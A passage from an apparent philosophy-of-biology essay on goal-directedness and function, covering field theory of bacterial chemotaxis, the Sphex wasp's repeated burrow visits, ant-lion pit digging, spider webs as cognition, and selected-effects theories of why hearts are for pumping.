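Babcock and McShea agree that a field is not enough for goal-directedness, since most things inside the Milky Way take no direction from it. An entity also needs internal mechanisms that respond to the field. But Babcock and McShea argue that these mechanisms don't provide the guidance, which has to come from something that carries information about where the goal is. A torpedo's circuits contain no such information before the sound arrives, and neither do a moth's neurons before light from the lamp reaches them. A bacterium's receptors would be the same wherever the food was.

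This is right about location. If someone moves the food, the cells will change course even though their machinery is the same. But changing the inside can also change the direction while the surroundings stay the same. A torpedo with its wires swapped turns away from the ship in the same field of sound. Sea turtles, one of Babcock and McShea's favourite examples, use the Earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where they hatched, and biologists think they learn that beach's magnetic character when they are very young. Two turtles from different beaches could therefore meet in mid-ocean, in the same magnetic field, and swim off in opposite directions.

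Babcock and McShea consider a similar case, an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another because a gene has switched. They reply that this involves two goal-directed systems, with light directing the organism's movement and a larger field of chemical signals in the growing body probably directing the gene. That larger field may explain how the switch was set, but once it is set, the organism's own state determines whether the same light attracts or repels it.

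The word "direction" can mean where the goal lies or which state is the goal. The surroundings provide information about where the goal lies, while the organism's internal organisation does much to determine which state is the goal. In chemotaxis, the cell also helps find the way. It detects only a concentration at any one point, so it can respond to the gradient only by swimming from place to place and retaining a trace of the concentrations it met earlier.

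Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* describes the bacterium as taking longer runs where food is more concentrated, which leaves out the cell's memory of earlier concentrations. A cell that worked this way would make long runs out of the food-rich water as well as into it, and would not gather there. The omission makes the gradient seem to contribute more to the cell's direction than it does.

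A further problem is that the chemical in the channel, methylaspartate, attracts *E. coli* because it resembles a natural amino acid, but the cells cannot use it as food. The gradient led them to their goal if that goal was a higher concentration of methylaspartate, but misled them if it was food, as a towed noisemaker misleads a torpedo. The gradient is the same under either description, so it cannot settle which is right. A defender of field theory could appeal to a larger field, the surroundings in which natural selection shaped the cell's receptors. But those surroundings are mostly in the past, and one attraction of the theory was that it explained the cell's behaviour by something present.

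### Agency as internal control

Babcock and McShea give the inside of the cell a special role in agency, which they keep separate from goal-directedness. On their view, an entity has agency to the extent that the fields directing it are inside it. A rock falling down a well is goal-directed to a very small degree, because gravity directs it to the bottom, but it has practically no agency, because it controls none of its own parts. A bacterium has some agency because it controls its flagella.

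Babcock and McShea illustrate this with two swimmers moving away from a beach. The first is caught in a strong current, which directs the swimmer from outside. The second is swimming out to escape the noise of some children. This swimmer has a want, which they take to be a large pattern of activity in the brain, and it directs the smaller parts that control the muscles. On this account agency does not require life, and they attribute some even to a hurricane, because its rotation as a whole directs the eye that forms within it.

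On Babcock and McShea's account, a bacterium has more agency outside a gradient than inside one, because outside it only the cell's own structure determines where it goes. A dung beetle likewise gains agency when an experimenter covers its eyes, although it can no longer keep to a straight line. Babcock and McShea welcome this surprising consequence. They say that organisms do best by giving up some control to their surroundings, and that a bacterium which stays outside every gradient is fully an agent but starves. They expect Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who connect agency with how a system maintains itself, to deny that such aimless swimming is agency.

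McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, had already argued that persistence and plasticity arise when an entity is partly free and partly directed by a larger field. Chemotaxis fits this account well. The cell needs its random tumbles to get off a bad course, but they would not take it in any particular direction without the gradient.

It is less clear that the cell gains control when it leaves the gradient. By the definition Babcock and McShea adopt, one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up as changes in the second. The internal signal affects the flagella in the same way whether or not there is a gradient. Their own point about dice also seems to count against the claim that the cell controls where it ends up. Someone who throws dice causes the result but does not control it, even if every step from hand to table follows fixed laws. Similarly, a bacterium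 tumbling at random through plain water seems to produce its own path without controlling where it leads.

### Wants as fields

People often pursue a goal when nothing around them indicates where it is. In the experiment with the metal plate, the person's moves were better than random even where the heat was too faint to feel, partly because they avoided the edges and tried new areas. The visible edge of the plate might count as a field, but it carried no information about where the heat was. The person's wish to find the heat source must have played a part.

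Babcock and McShea treat intentions and other wants as fields too. They follow David Hume, who held that reasoning cannot move anyone to act without some desire. A woman who means to buy bread may think about her car keys, then the traffic, then talk to a friend on the phone for twenty minutes, but afterwards her thoughts return to the bread. The intention lasts while her thoughts come and go, and it brings them back, as the gradient brings back the cell. Babcock and McShea conclude that the intention is inside her but outside her conscious thoughts.

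Larger fields in turn direct the intention. A newspaper advertisement or the smell of a bakery may have prompted it. A fear of spiders in six-month-old babies is harder to explain this way, since they may never have encountered a spider. Babcock and McShea trace the fear to chemical signals that shaped the babies' brains as they grew, and to the environment in which their ancestors evolved.

This treatment lets field theory answer the problem of the philosopher's stone. Although there was no stone, the alchemists' desire for it was real and could keep directing their work. The drawback is that the directing field is now inside the person.

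It also depends on a claim about the brain for which there is little evidence so far. Babcock and McShea mean literally that a want is larger than the activity it directs and surrounds that activity. They cite research suggesting that emotions involve networks spread widely across the brain, but acknowledge that neuroscientists know little about how wants affect thought. Even if wants turned out to be small and to sit beside the thoughts they direct, the shopper's mind would still return to the bread after the phone call. Her persistence seems to need something, whatever its size, that lasts through the interruption and can still influence what she does next.

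## The digger wasp: what stereotyped behaviour shows

Some digger wasps, if interrupted at a particular moment, go back and repeat a step they have just finished instead of carrying on from where they were. Writers on the mind have often taken this as proof that insects only seem to act for a purpose. The wasps' behaviour is stereotyped, meaning that once something triggers it, it runs in the same order and its results do little to change it.

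A female of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow and hunts crickets, which she paralyses with her sting. She drags each cricket home, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside for a moment, apparently to check the burrow. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. She lays an egg, seals the burrow and leaves, and the grub that hatches feeds on the fresh meat.

### Fabre's forty trials

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) recounts an experiment that the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879. Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while the wasp was underground. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went down again alone. He did this forty times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in. The other wasps he tried in that colony behaved the same way, and so did the next year's generation.

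Fabre then tried a colony some distance away. After two or three trials, a wasp seized her cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, in another place, the wasp he tested kept repeating the visit. Fabre concluded that the wasps that stopped repeating it were a clever minority. Keijzer points out that he gave no reason for treating them as the exception, though doing so suited his belief that God had given each species fixed instincts.

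Others later ran the same test, in some cases on wasps that hunt grasshoppers or caterpillars instead of crickets. George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who disagreed with Fabre about instinct, tried it around 1900. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends included it in a study published in 1941, and Walter Teschner repeated it in 1959.

| Who ran the test | Wasp | Repeated visits |
|---|---|---|
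| Fabre, first colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | Forty with one wasp, until Fabre gave up |
| Fabre, second colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | Two or three with the first wasp |
| The Peckhams | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | About four to seven, depending on the day |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four |
| Teschner | *Podalonia affinis*, one wasp | Fifteen |

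The Peckhams' wasp could break out of the routine, but there is no sign that she remembered how. She made more visits on the last day of the experiment than on the first.

Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She worked with 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to fifteen places, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten took the prey straight in at some point, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition Fabre described was therefore common but far from universal, and we cannot tell from fifteen trials whether the twelve would have stopped if the trials had continued.

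### How the story lost its exceptions

In 1931 H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described Fabre's forty trials in *The Science of Life*, and mentioned the Peckhams' different result in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge cited the book in his own 1963 book on the brain, and Keijzer thinks he took the story from it. Wooldridge compared the wasp's routine to a set of subroutines in a computer. He left out both the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name. Most of his readers knew little about insects, and without Fabre's name they would have struggled to check the story.

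The philosopher Daniel Dennett began quoting Wooldridge's version in 1973, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought it to a wide audience in *Scientific American* in 1982. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routine that looks intelligent, and called it "totally opposite to what we feel we are all about". In 1984 Dennett used the wasp in discussing free will, to express the fear that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously. The story spread through books on philosophy and cognitive science, and one claimed that an experimenter could trick every *Sphex* wasp this way. NC State University's *Case Study*, a teaching page on sand wasps, uses Fabre's test as a clear illustration of innate behaviour.

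Keijzer suggests that the story is so memorable because the experimenter seems to control the wasp completely. He cites a psychology experiment in which moving shapes usually looked alive to viewers, but not when the viewers could start the display themselves. This may explain the story's appeal, but being easy to control is poor evidence that an animal has no goal. A person can make a dog run across a park forty times by throwing a ball, and this works because the dog wants the ball.

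### The goose and the missing egg

When a greylag goose sees an egg just outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, places her beak beyond the egg and rolls it back towards her. Eggs tend to roll off to one side, so she moves her beak from side to side to keep the egg on course. If someone takes the egg away after she has begun, she still draws her head all the way back to the nest, but the sideways corrections stop.

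Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the study of animal behaviour, described this in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). The backward pull is an instinctive pattern of the kind biologists came to call a fixed action pattern. This is an inherited sequence of movements that a particular stimulus sets off and that then runs to its end. The sideways movement is a taxis, a movement steered by a stimulus. It is under negative feedback, like the torpedo's steering, while the pull has no feedback once it has started. In *Evolution and modification of behaviour* (1965), Lorenz held that steering mechanisms determine both the direction and the timing of a movement pattern, and that they do not depend on learning.

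If the egg slips away while a goose is rolling it back to her nest, she finishes the pull without it, settles on the nest, notices the egg outside and begins again. A single pull, like a snake's strike, cannot change course, but the retrieval as a whole responds to whether the egg is still outside. The empty pull is sometimes offered as proof that the goose is not trying to get anything back, but it doesn't show this, because flexible behaviour can include fixed steps.

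Baerends found the same in the wasp that repeated its visit up to twenty times. A female of this species looks after several nests at once, each at a different stage. She starts a day's work on a nest by visiting it without prey, and Baerends showed that this visit determines how many caterpillars she brings. He replaced natural nests with plaster ones whose contents he could change, and the wasps adjusted their deliveries to what they found. The effect of one inspection could last into the next day. The caterpillar test alone would not reveal that the wasp kept track of her nests in this way.

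### Sealing an empty burrow

Another of Fabre's experiments is harder to explain away. He waited until a wasp was sealing a burrow where she had left a paralysed bush-cricket with her egg on it. He pushed her aside, cleared the passage and took out the bush-cricket and the egg. The wasp went in for a few moments, then came out and sealed the empty burrow as carefully as before. Fabre left it for nearly a week in case she meant to use it again, but she did not come back.

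This is the reverse of the goose's case. The wasp adjusted the details of her work, choosing grains of sand and packing them into the passage, but she kept to the usual order of tasks even after it had stopped making sense. When Fabre opened the passage, she filled it again, so she persisted in closing the burrow. Sealing the burrow serves to protect the egg, but that may be only the function of the behaviour and not the wasp's goal. On this reading, her goal was a closed burrow, which is narrower than the goal an observer would naturally suppose.

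How rigid a wasp appears also depends on what the experimenter does to her. Wasps of the same species drag their prey by its antennae. When Fabre cut the antennae short, one wasp gripped the stumps, and when he cut off the stumps, she used one of the feelers beside the prey's mouth. If he had stopped there, he could have reported that she was resourceful. But when he removed the feelers too, she tried to grip the smooth head, failed, and never took hold of a leg, even when he held one against her jaws.

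Sometimes the disturbance occurs without an experimenter. Teschner watched a wasp that had dug her burrow on a steep sandy slope, where the caterpillar slid away each time she let go to turn round. After six failed attempts, she gripped the caterpillar by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and held it back with her legs while she turned.

### Simple rules and the *Portia* spider

Rigid behaviour is different from a simple mechanism, though Wooldridge's comparison with subroutines makes the two easy to confuse. The detours of the *Portia* spiders mentioned earlier are flexible even if the rule behind them is simple.

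The main evidence for such a rule comes from experiments that Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew published in 1999. Their spiders could see a lure and two raised routes towards it, one of which had a gap. Before moving, the spiders looked over both routes. Their gaze tended to follow a horizontal beam and turn back where the beam ended, so they gradually looked more at the complete route until it held most of their gaze, and they usually took that route. A spider could do this without a map of the whole journey. But it looks before it sets out, so it isn't just reacting to whatever lines it sees as it walks.

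In 2016, Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson set a harder task for fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spiders. Each spider began on top of a tower, where it could see two boxes, only one of which contained prey. The tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid, and a separate walkway led from the platform to each box. After climbing down, a spider could no longer see the prey, and some had to pass the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All fifteen species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

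A rule that uses only the lines in view at each moment cannot explain this, since the spider must have kept some information from the top of the tower. That information might be a planned route, or just a direction it remembered and used when it reached the walkways. The case for planning is therefore stronger than Okasha's summary of the earlier work suggests, but the question is not settled.

### The argument from rigidity

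The usual argument about the wasp has two steps of observation and one of principle:

1. Each time someone moves the cricket, the wasp repeats her visit to the burrow.
2. The repeated visit does nothing to help get the cricket inside.
3. An animal with the goal of getting the cricket inside would leave out a step that did nothing to help.
4. So the wasp does not have that goal.

The first premise is true of some wasps and false of others. Supporters of the argument could restrict it to wasps that never stop repeating the burrow visit. But then, if two wasps of the same species hunted, dug and carried in the same way and only one dropped the visit after three trials, only that one would have been trying to store her cricket. It seems more natural to say that both were trying to store their crickets and that one was less flexible about how.

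The second premise is doubtful too. Teschner saw that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so that they come out head first, ready to grab the prey and back into the burrow with it. To skip the visit, such a wasp would have to learn to turn outside. It is unclear whether Fabre's wasps were turning round inside. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again kept the prey from getting stuck in the tunnel. A new inspection might also reveal an intruder that slipped in while the wasp was fetching her cricket, and Fabre once saw a smaller wasp take over what was apparently a *Sphex* burrow. None of this explains why the wasp sealed the empty burrow, since doing so protected nothing.

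The third premise is the weakest, because it requires the animal not only to have the goal but also to recognise when a step is useless. People often fail to meet this standard. Someone leaving for a holiday may lock the door, go back for a hat, and then try the handle three times, although she wants only to leave the house secure. Starting again can even be sensible, and pilots often learn to restart a checklist after an interruption because repeating a few checks does less harm than missing one.

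Biologists have long recognised that persistence can be unintelligent. Russell (2018), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, a chapter first published in 1945, describes a pair of sparrows that nested in the gutter of his house and rebuilt the nest there each time someone swept it away. He listed varied effort and stopping when the goal is reached among the normal signs of goal-directed activity, but allowed exceptions. Ernst Mayr went further. In his view, a process can be goal-directed whether it is guided by a closed program, which contains only inherited instructions, or an open one, which experience can modify.

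Ernest Nagel objected that this would count the knee reflex as goal-directed. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, whether or not the kick achieves anything, and hardly anyone would say that the kick has a goal. If all of the wasp's behaviour were like that, there would be little reason to attribute a goal to her, and the argument from rigidity is right to that extent. But when a wasp comes out and finds her cricket gone, she looks for it and brings it back. In Brockmann's test she had to find it in fifteen different places, and whenever Brockmann finally left the prey where the wasp had put it, the wasp pulled it in. By the criteria of persistence and plasticity, the fetching is evidence for a goal, and it comes from the same experiment as the useless visits.

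The repetition is stronger evidence against a narrower claim, that the wasp represents a stocked burrow to herself and chooses each step as a means to it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote in 2004 that the wasp seems to have no conception of the overall goal. That may well be true, but the checks on the locked door show that even a creature with such a conception can repeat a useless step. Psychologists test for this more directly by changing the value of an outcome and seeing whether the animal still works for it.

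## The ant-lion and its pit: whether the trapper or the trap has the purpose

A digger wasp goes out to find a cricket, but an ant-lion larva digs a pit in sand and waits for ants to fall in. An ant slides down the pit because the slope is steep and loose, whether or not the larva moves. The larva and the pit therefore both contribute to the catch, but in different ways.

### Digging in a spiral

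The larva starts near the surface, moving backwards in a circle and flicking sand away with jerks of its head and closed jaws. This leaves a circular trench. The larva then spirals inwards, still moving backwards, and deepens the trench into a cone. It may then wait at the bottom for months.

Wormlions, the larvae of certain flies, dig similar pits by staying at the centre and throwing sand out. Franks, Worley and colleagues (2019), in *Digging the optimum pit*, investigated what the ant-lion gains from its spiral. When mixed sand slides down a slope, large and small grains tend to separate. As the ant-lion digs, small avalanches run into the trench and leave the large grains at the bottom, where the ant-lion can throw them out. Large grains also fly further than small ones, because air resistance slows them less, so fewer land back in the pit. The finished pit is lined with fine, slippery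 sand.

Franks and colleagues put 16 larvae in pots of beach sand mixed with larger coloured grains, and laid a paper ring around the digging area to catch what the larvae threw out. Three larvae dug little or nothing. The other 13 threw out 1.30 times as many large grains as expected from indiscriminate throwing (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 1.45). In a computer simulation, spiral digging removed up to 1.40 times the expected amount, and central digging only about 1.05 times. The larvae's result therefore fits spiral digging but not central digging.

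The evidence that a spiral saves time comes only from the simulation, since the real larvae dug in their usual way. In the simulation, a well-chosen spiral finished the pit in about 300 steps, and central digging took 500. A spiral that started twice as far out took 600, so the larva benefits only if its first circle suits the size of the pit. The real larvae started at about half the final radius, fairly close to the quickest starting point in the simulation.

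### A slope that almost gives way

Dry sand slides if its slope is too steep. Larvae of the same species dug pits in a fine sand that could hold a crater wall at 41.6 degrees. The pit walls would have sloped at about 37 degrees if the larva had been exactly at the lowest point, but many larvae had moved slightly off centre after digging and set off small slides that made the walls shallower. The further off centre a larva was, the longer it took to catch an ant. Seven of 24 larvae caught their ant without throwing sand or biting a second time. The others threw sand, bit again or did both, and none of the ants escaped.

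Franks and colleagues describe avalanches carrying ants down to the larva's jaws, but the ants may not start these avalanches. *Fine sand particles enable antlions to build pitfall traps* (Devetak, Podlesnik and colleagues, 2020) cites later experiments in which ants near the rim slid a good deal without setting off an avalanche, whereas sand thrown by the larva did set off avalanches. This would explain why a slope slightly below the limit works well. The ant slips on it, but the sand holds until the larva disturbs it.

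### How much of the design is in the sand

Devetak and colleagues used a laser scanner to measure the pits of two ant-lion species from Cyprus. They gave one species, *Myrmeleon hyalinus*, three sands of different fineness and measured the front wall of its pits, which is the steepest. They also measured the steepest slope each sand could hold by slowly turning a half-filled drum until the sand slid.

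| Grain size | Steepest slope in the drum | Front wall of the pit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.11 mm | 62° | 60° |
| 0.11 to 0.23 mm | 39° | 46° |
| 0.23 to 0.54 mm | 37° | 37° |

A larva that simply dug until the sides were about to slide would produce much the same walls, so the walls don't show that the larva adapts its design to the material. The exception is the middle row, where the wall was steeper than the turning drum suggested was possible. Devetak and colleagues point out that such drums give lower readings than some other methods, and that larvae make their walls more stable by throwing out the coarser grains.

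The other species, *Cueta lineosa*, normally digs a steep shaft at the bottom of a wider funnel. When Devetak and colleagues put *M. hyalinus* in sand from *C. lineosa*'s habitat, it dug the same kind of double pit. *C. lineosa* would not dig at all in sand from *M. hyalinus*'s habitat. The shape of a pit is therefore poor evidence of what the larva is aiming at.

The choice of where to dig is better evidence that the larva has a purpose, because the larva, not the sand, determines the location. Barkae, Scharf and colleagues (2012) found in *Jack of All Trades, Master of All* that larvae of each species, when alone, preferred the soil in which they caught more prey.

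The larva also throws out sand that slides into its pit, and digs deeper when necessary. Powers's test is meant to detect this kind of correction. A spoonful of sand tipped into the pit should make it shallower, but if a larva is at the bottom, the pit soon returns to its former depth.

How a larva knows when to stop digging is less clear. Franks and colleagues suggest that it may stop once only fine grains are falling back into the pit. They derived this rule from their simulation and did not test it on larvae. One test would be to drop coarse grains repeatedly into a finished pit and see whether the larva keeps digging longer than it does with fine ones.

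### A fixed throw and a variable aim

An ant-lion larva can throw sand only backwards because of the way its head joins its body. To hit an ant in front of it, the larva must first turn its back on the ant. Lo Bello, De Agrò and Vallortigara (2026), in *Antlion larvae follow optimality rules in body orientation during sand tossing*, studied this turn by sliding vibrating bristles up and down one side of a pit to imitate a struggling insect.

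The larvae threw sand in only 45 of 128 trials, perhaps because the bristles were a poor imitation. In 28 of those trials, the larva began at an angle that made one direction of turn shorter than the other. It turned the shorter way in 19, the longer way in three, and not at all in six. When it already had its back to the bristles, it almost always stayed where it was.

This resembles the greylag goose rolling an egg, in that the throw is much the same each time while the turn depends on where the prey is. Some larvae began throwing before they were facing the right way. Lo Bello and colleagues suggest that these larvae turned because their first throws had missed, but describe this as speculative. The vibrations could have guided the turn without the larva registering a miss.

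### Failed captures and learned warnings

The larva's digging and throwing movements vary little. The pit's location and size and the direction the larva faces vary a good deal, but it is harder to show that any of this variation depends on whether the larva's earlier efforts succeeded.

In *Response of pit-building antlions to repeated unsuccessful encounters with prey*, Scharf, Barkae and Ovadia (2010) put beetle larvae into the pits of one group of ant-lions and removed the larvae before the ant-lions could eat them. A second group ate its prey, and a third received none. The first two groups kept widening their pits at a steady rate, while the third widened theirs more slowly as time passed. So the ant-lions responded to a failed capture much as they did to a meal.

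Scharf and colleagues interpret this as sensible investment, since prey that escapes is still evidence of prey nearby. On that reading, the larva is using information about its surroundings rather than learning from failure. A simpler explanation may be that some of the extra digging was repair, because the third group was left undisturbed, whereas prey and forceps had been in the other groups' pits.

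Ant-lions can also learn. In *Learning in a sedentary insect predator*, Guillette, Markarian and Hollis (2009) trained larvae by letting sand fall nearby just before each meal. Other larvae felt the same vibration from falling sand at a time unrelated to food. The trained larvae began to move their heads and jaws when they felt the vibration, but only if the sand fell close to the pit. In their review *Associative Learning in Insects* (2011), Hollis and Guillette explain that the nearby vibration often shook sand into the pit, and that these movements freed the larva's jaws. Trained larvae also sucked out the contents of their prey faster and ended up with larger pits.

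Hollis, Cogswell and colleagues (2011), in *Specialized Learning in Antlions*, then tested whether this affected how fast the larvae grew up. After 70 days, 15 of 19 trained larvae and 6 of 17 untrained ones had formed a pupa, the stage before the winged adult. Both groups got the same food at the same times. The trained larvae may have released digestive juices before food arrived, as Pavlov's dogs produced saliva.

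Some of the trained larvae also occasionally threw sand when they felt the vibration. Throwing sand made no difference to what they caught, because the experimenters dropped the food straight into the pit. The experiment therefore shows that an ant-lion can learn to expect food. To show that an ant-lion changes its behaviour because of the results, an experimenter would have to make the food depend on that behaviour.

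Kuszewska, Miler and colleagues (2016), in *Sedentary antlion larvae*, came closer to such a test. They trained some larvae to associate a vibration with losing their prey, by removing it with forceps after the vibration. When these larvae later felt the vibration while holding prey, 24 of 26 began to bury it, compared with 9 of 26 untrained larvae. In another experiment, trained larvae had felt a stronger vibration before large prey and a weaker one before small prey. When they felt the stronger vibration while holding small prey, 11 of 18 dropped it, while none of the untrained larvae did.

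In one case the larva seems to be trying to keep its food, and in the other to get a better meal. But burying prey may be an inherited response to any threat of losing it, and the vibration may have come to trigger that response. To tell which explanation is right, Kuszewska and colleagues would have needed to compare larvae for which burying saved the prey with larvae for which it did not. By the criteria of persistence and plasticity, the larva's repairs and aimed throws are already evidence that it has goals. We still don't know how far it can revise its methods when they fail.

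### The empty pit, the dead hunter's snare and the flytrap

Suppose a hunter sets a wire snare and dies the same night. In the morning a rabbit runs into the loop and pulls it tight. The snare has worked and is still for catching rabbits, but nobody is now trying to catch one. If a fallen branch had jammed the loop open, it would have stayed that way.

A finished pit, like the snare, has a function but no goal, because it makes ants slide without correcting anything. When a wall becomes too steep, the sand does slide back to a stable slope, but only as the marble rolls back to the bottom of the bowl. This does not preserve the trap, because each slide leaves the pit shallower and only the larva makes it deep again.

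The pit is also less complete as a trap than the snare. A snare can hold a rabbit without the hunter, but a pit only delivers ants to the larva, which has to seize them. Devetak and colleagues mention experiments on artificial pits without a larva, in which ants tried to escape by the gentler wall. When a larva was present, they tended to go towards the steeper one.

With a Venus flytrap, the trap is part of the trapper. Each trap is a leaf with a few sensitive hairs on its inner surface. A single touch normally has no visible effect, but a second within about 20 seconds makes the leaf snap shut. If a trapped insect keeps touching the hairs as it struggles, the leaf seals itself and produces digestive juices. If the leaf has caught nothing, it reopens after a day or so.

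The flytrap shows that whether a trap has a goal does not depend on whether it is part of a body. The leaf belongs to a living thing, but we can say that its function is to catch insects without saying that it wants or seeks them. If catching insects is anyone's goal, it is the plant's. Unlike the snare and the pit, the leaf can respond to what it has caught, so the plant has at least a little of the control that the ant-lion has to supply from outside its pit.

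### A purpose derived from the digger

On the simplest account, the pit's purpose is derived, like the snare's. The pit is for catching ants only through its connection with the larva. This explains why two holes of the same shape can have different purposes. The experimenters' artificial pits resembled real ones but were for finding out how ants move.

An obvious difficulty is that the hunter had a plan and the larva probably does not. In the second book of his *Physics*, Aristotle observed that spiders, ants and similar creatures make things without craft, inquiry or deliberation, which led some people to wonder whether they work by intelligence. He concluded instead that natural processes can be for an end without anyone deliberating. He added that even a craft does not deliberate, and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, ships would come about by nature.

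Aristotle's reasoning removes the need for a plan, but it does not give the pit a purpose of its own. In the same book he distinguishes natural things, which have a source of change within themselves, from artefacts, which do not. He discusses a buried wooden bed, which would produce wood and not another bed if it sprouted. Likewise, nothing in the sand of the pit tends towards the shape of a funnel. The source of that shape is in the larva, even though the larva digs by nature.

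It is harder to say which of the larva's goals gives the pit its purpose. The ant-lion's goal might be only a steep-sided hole, just as the digger wasp's may have been only a closed burrow. The larva would then be aiming at the pit itself, but the pit's purpose of catching ants would have to come from somewhere else, presumably from the advantage such holes gave the larva's ancestors.

Some evidence suggests that the larva's digging is more closely connected with food. Kuszewska and colleagues cite work in which hungry ant-lions used pits, while well-fed ones tended to lie in ambush without one. A larva whose only goal was to have a hole would have no reason to care less about it after a meal. But hunger could also switch the digging on and off without the larva connecting digging with food. Either way, the pit's purpose is derived, though it is uncertain how much of it comes from this particular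 larva and how much from the history of its species.

### The pit as an effect of genes

Richard Dawkins offered an account based on that history in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An organism's phenotype is the traits that its genes help to produce, such as its colour or the length of its legs. Dawkins argued that biologists had no good reason to count only traits of the body. If some beavers build better dams because of their genes, and leave more offspring as a result, then natural selection acts on the dam just as it acts on their teeth, and the dam is part of the beaver's extended phenotype.

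Franks and colleagues describe the ant-lion's pit in these terms. Because the larva uses sand that it finds, selection can act only on how it uses the sand, whereas a spider's genes also affect the silk itself. Their results make it plausible that selection has shaped the digging, but they did not compare larvae with different genes. When *M. hyalinus* digs a steeper pit in finer sand, the difference between its pits comes from the sand, and differences count in Dawkins's sense only if they come from differences in the larvae's genes.

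This condition keeps the extended phenotype from including everything an animal makes. Dawkins denied that a building is part of its architect's extended phenotype, because a good design does not make the architect's particular genes more common than their rivals. An extended phenotype can also include effects on other animals, so the infected ant's climb can be part of the liver fluke's phenotype even though the ant's muscles perform it. This gives a reason to say that the climb has a function for the fluke.

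The extended phenotype explains where the pit came from and why pits like it became common. It does not imply that the fluke's genes, or the ant-lion's, have the goal. Dawkins often wrote of genes as if they had interests, but he did so to work out which traits selection would favour. The ant-lion's genes helped to build a larva that detects when its pit collapses and starts digging, but the genes do not detect or dig anything themselves. One can therefore accept the whole account and still say that only the larva is trying to catch an ant.

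### Where a spider ends

Hilton Japyassú and Kevin Laland argued in 2017 that a spider's web is part of its cognitive system, the system with which it takes in and uses information. An orb-web spider sits at the centre of its web and feels the threads vibrate. It can tighten some threads to become more sensitive to prey in that part of the web. In one experiment of the kind they rely on, hungry spiders built tighter webs than well-fed spiders and were quicker to attack small flies. Well-fed spiders also attacked small flies quickly when the experimenter moved them onto the tighter webs.

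Japyassú and Laland use a test called mutual manipulability. Under this test, a component is part of a system if changing the component changes what the system does, and changing the state of the system changes the component. A spider's web seems to pass, because altering its tension changes which prey the spider attends to, and making the spider hungry changes the tension of the web it builds.

If this reasoning also applied to the pit, the pit would be part of the larva, much as the leaf is part of the flytrap. The pit seems to pass the test, since tipping sand into it makes the larva dig, and making the larva hungry affects whether it digs a pit at all. But an ant on the slope passes too, and it is not part of the larva. The ant's movements make the larva turn, and the sand the larva throws makes the ant slide. A defender could add that the pit, unlike the ant, is in constant use, but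 so is the sand under the pit, which supports the larva and carries vibrations to it.

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have made this objection to claims about extended minds in general. They hold that interacting closely with a cognitive process does not make something part of it. Similarly, the air that completes a thermostat's feedback loop is not part of the thermostat.

Japyassú and Laland have a stronger case for the web than anyone could make for the pit. The spider adjusts its threads in ways that alter what it can detect, so the web helps select prey. There is no comparable evidence that an ant-lion shapes its pit to sense better. According to Hollis and Guillette, larvae can detect prey as far as 10 centimetres beyond the edge of the pit, through vibrations that reach them through sand they have not dug.

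Even if we counted the pit as part of a larger system, the goal would not have to be spread evenly through that system. A stag's antlers are part of the stag, but they do not share its goals. The larva makes the corrections, and it can keep making them without this particular pit. Franks and colleagues collected 16 larvae from their pits at the bottom of a hedgerow in Guernsey, and many began digging new pits within an hour of reaching fresh sand.

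## The heart: how the purposes of organs depend on the organism

An animal cannot abandon its heart and make another, as an ant-lion can with its pit. Each beat of a human heart pushes blood round the body, and the valves make a double thump as they close. The pumping and the thumping are equally regular and come from the same contractions, yet the heart is for pumping blood, not for making a sound. Philosophers have offered three main theories to explain why.

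### What hearts did in the past

Larry Wright, who described the plankton, proposed in 1973 that a function explains why the thing that has it is there. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), sets out his definition. The function of *X* is *Z* if and only if:

1. *X* is there because it does *Z*; and
2. *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. The definition also fits artefacts, since people make chairs partly for the comfort of sitting on them.

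But Wright's definition also fits things that have no function. In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who runs chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak, and before the scientist can mend it, he breathes the gas and passes out. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release is a consequence of the leak, but releasing gas is not the leak's function.

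Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided this problem by tying biological functions to a history of reproduction and selection. In Neander's version, an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did in the animal's ancestors that led natural selection to favour the genes behind them. A diseased heart comes from a long line of hearts that pumped, so it should pump even if it can't, whereas a leak has no such ancestry. This selected-effects theory is the dominant theory of function in the philosophy of biology.

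The hardest case for the selected-effects theory is a creature with no ancestors. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of him. The copy's heart would keep it alive just as Davidson's did, but according to the theory that heart would have no function, and no failure of it would count as a malfunction. Millikan and Neander accept this result. They can reply that a theory about real animals need not fit our intuitions about a creature that will never exist.

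Boorse also gives the real example of sea turtles, which dig holes for their eggs with flippers that presumably evolved for swimming. He still takes digging to be a function of the flippers. Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 version of the theory can explain this because it counts only recent selection. If turtles that dug well have left more young, selection has helped to keep the flippers as they are, whatever it first favoured them for. His version also implies that eyes are no longer for seeing in fish that have long lived in darkness.

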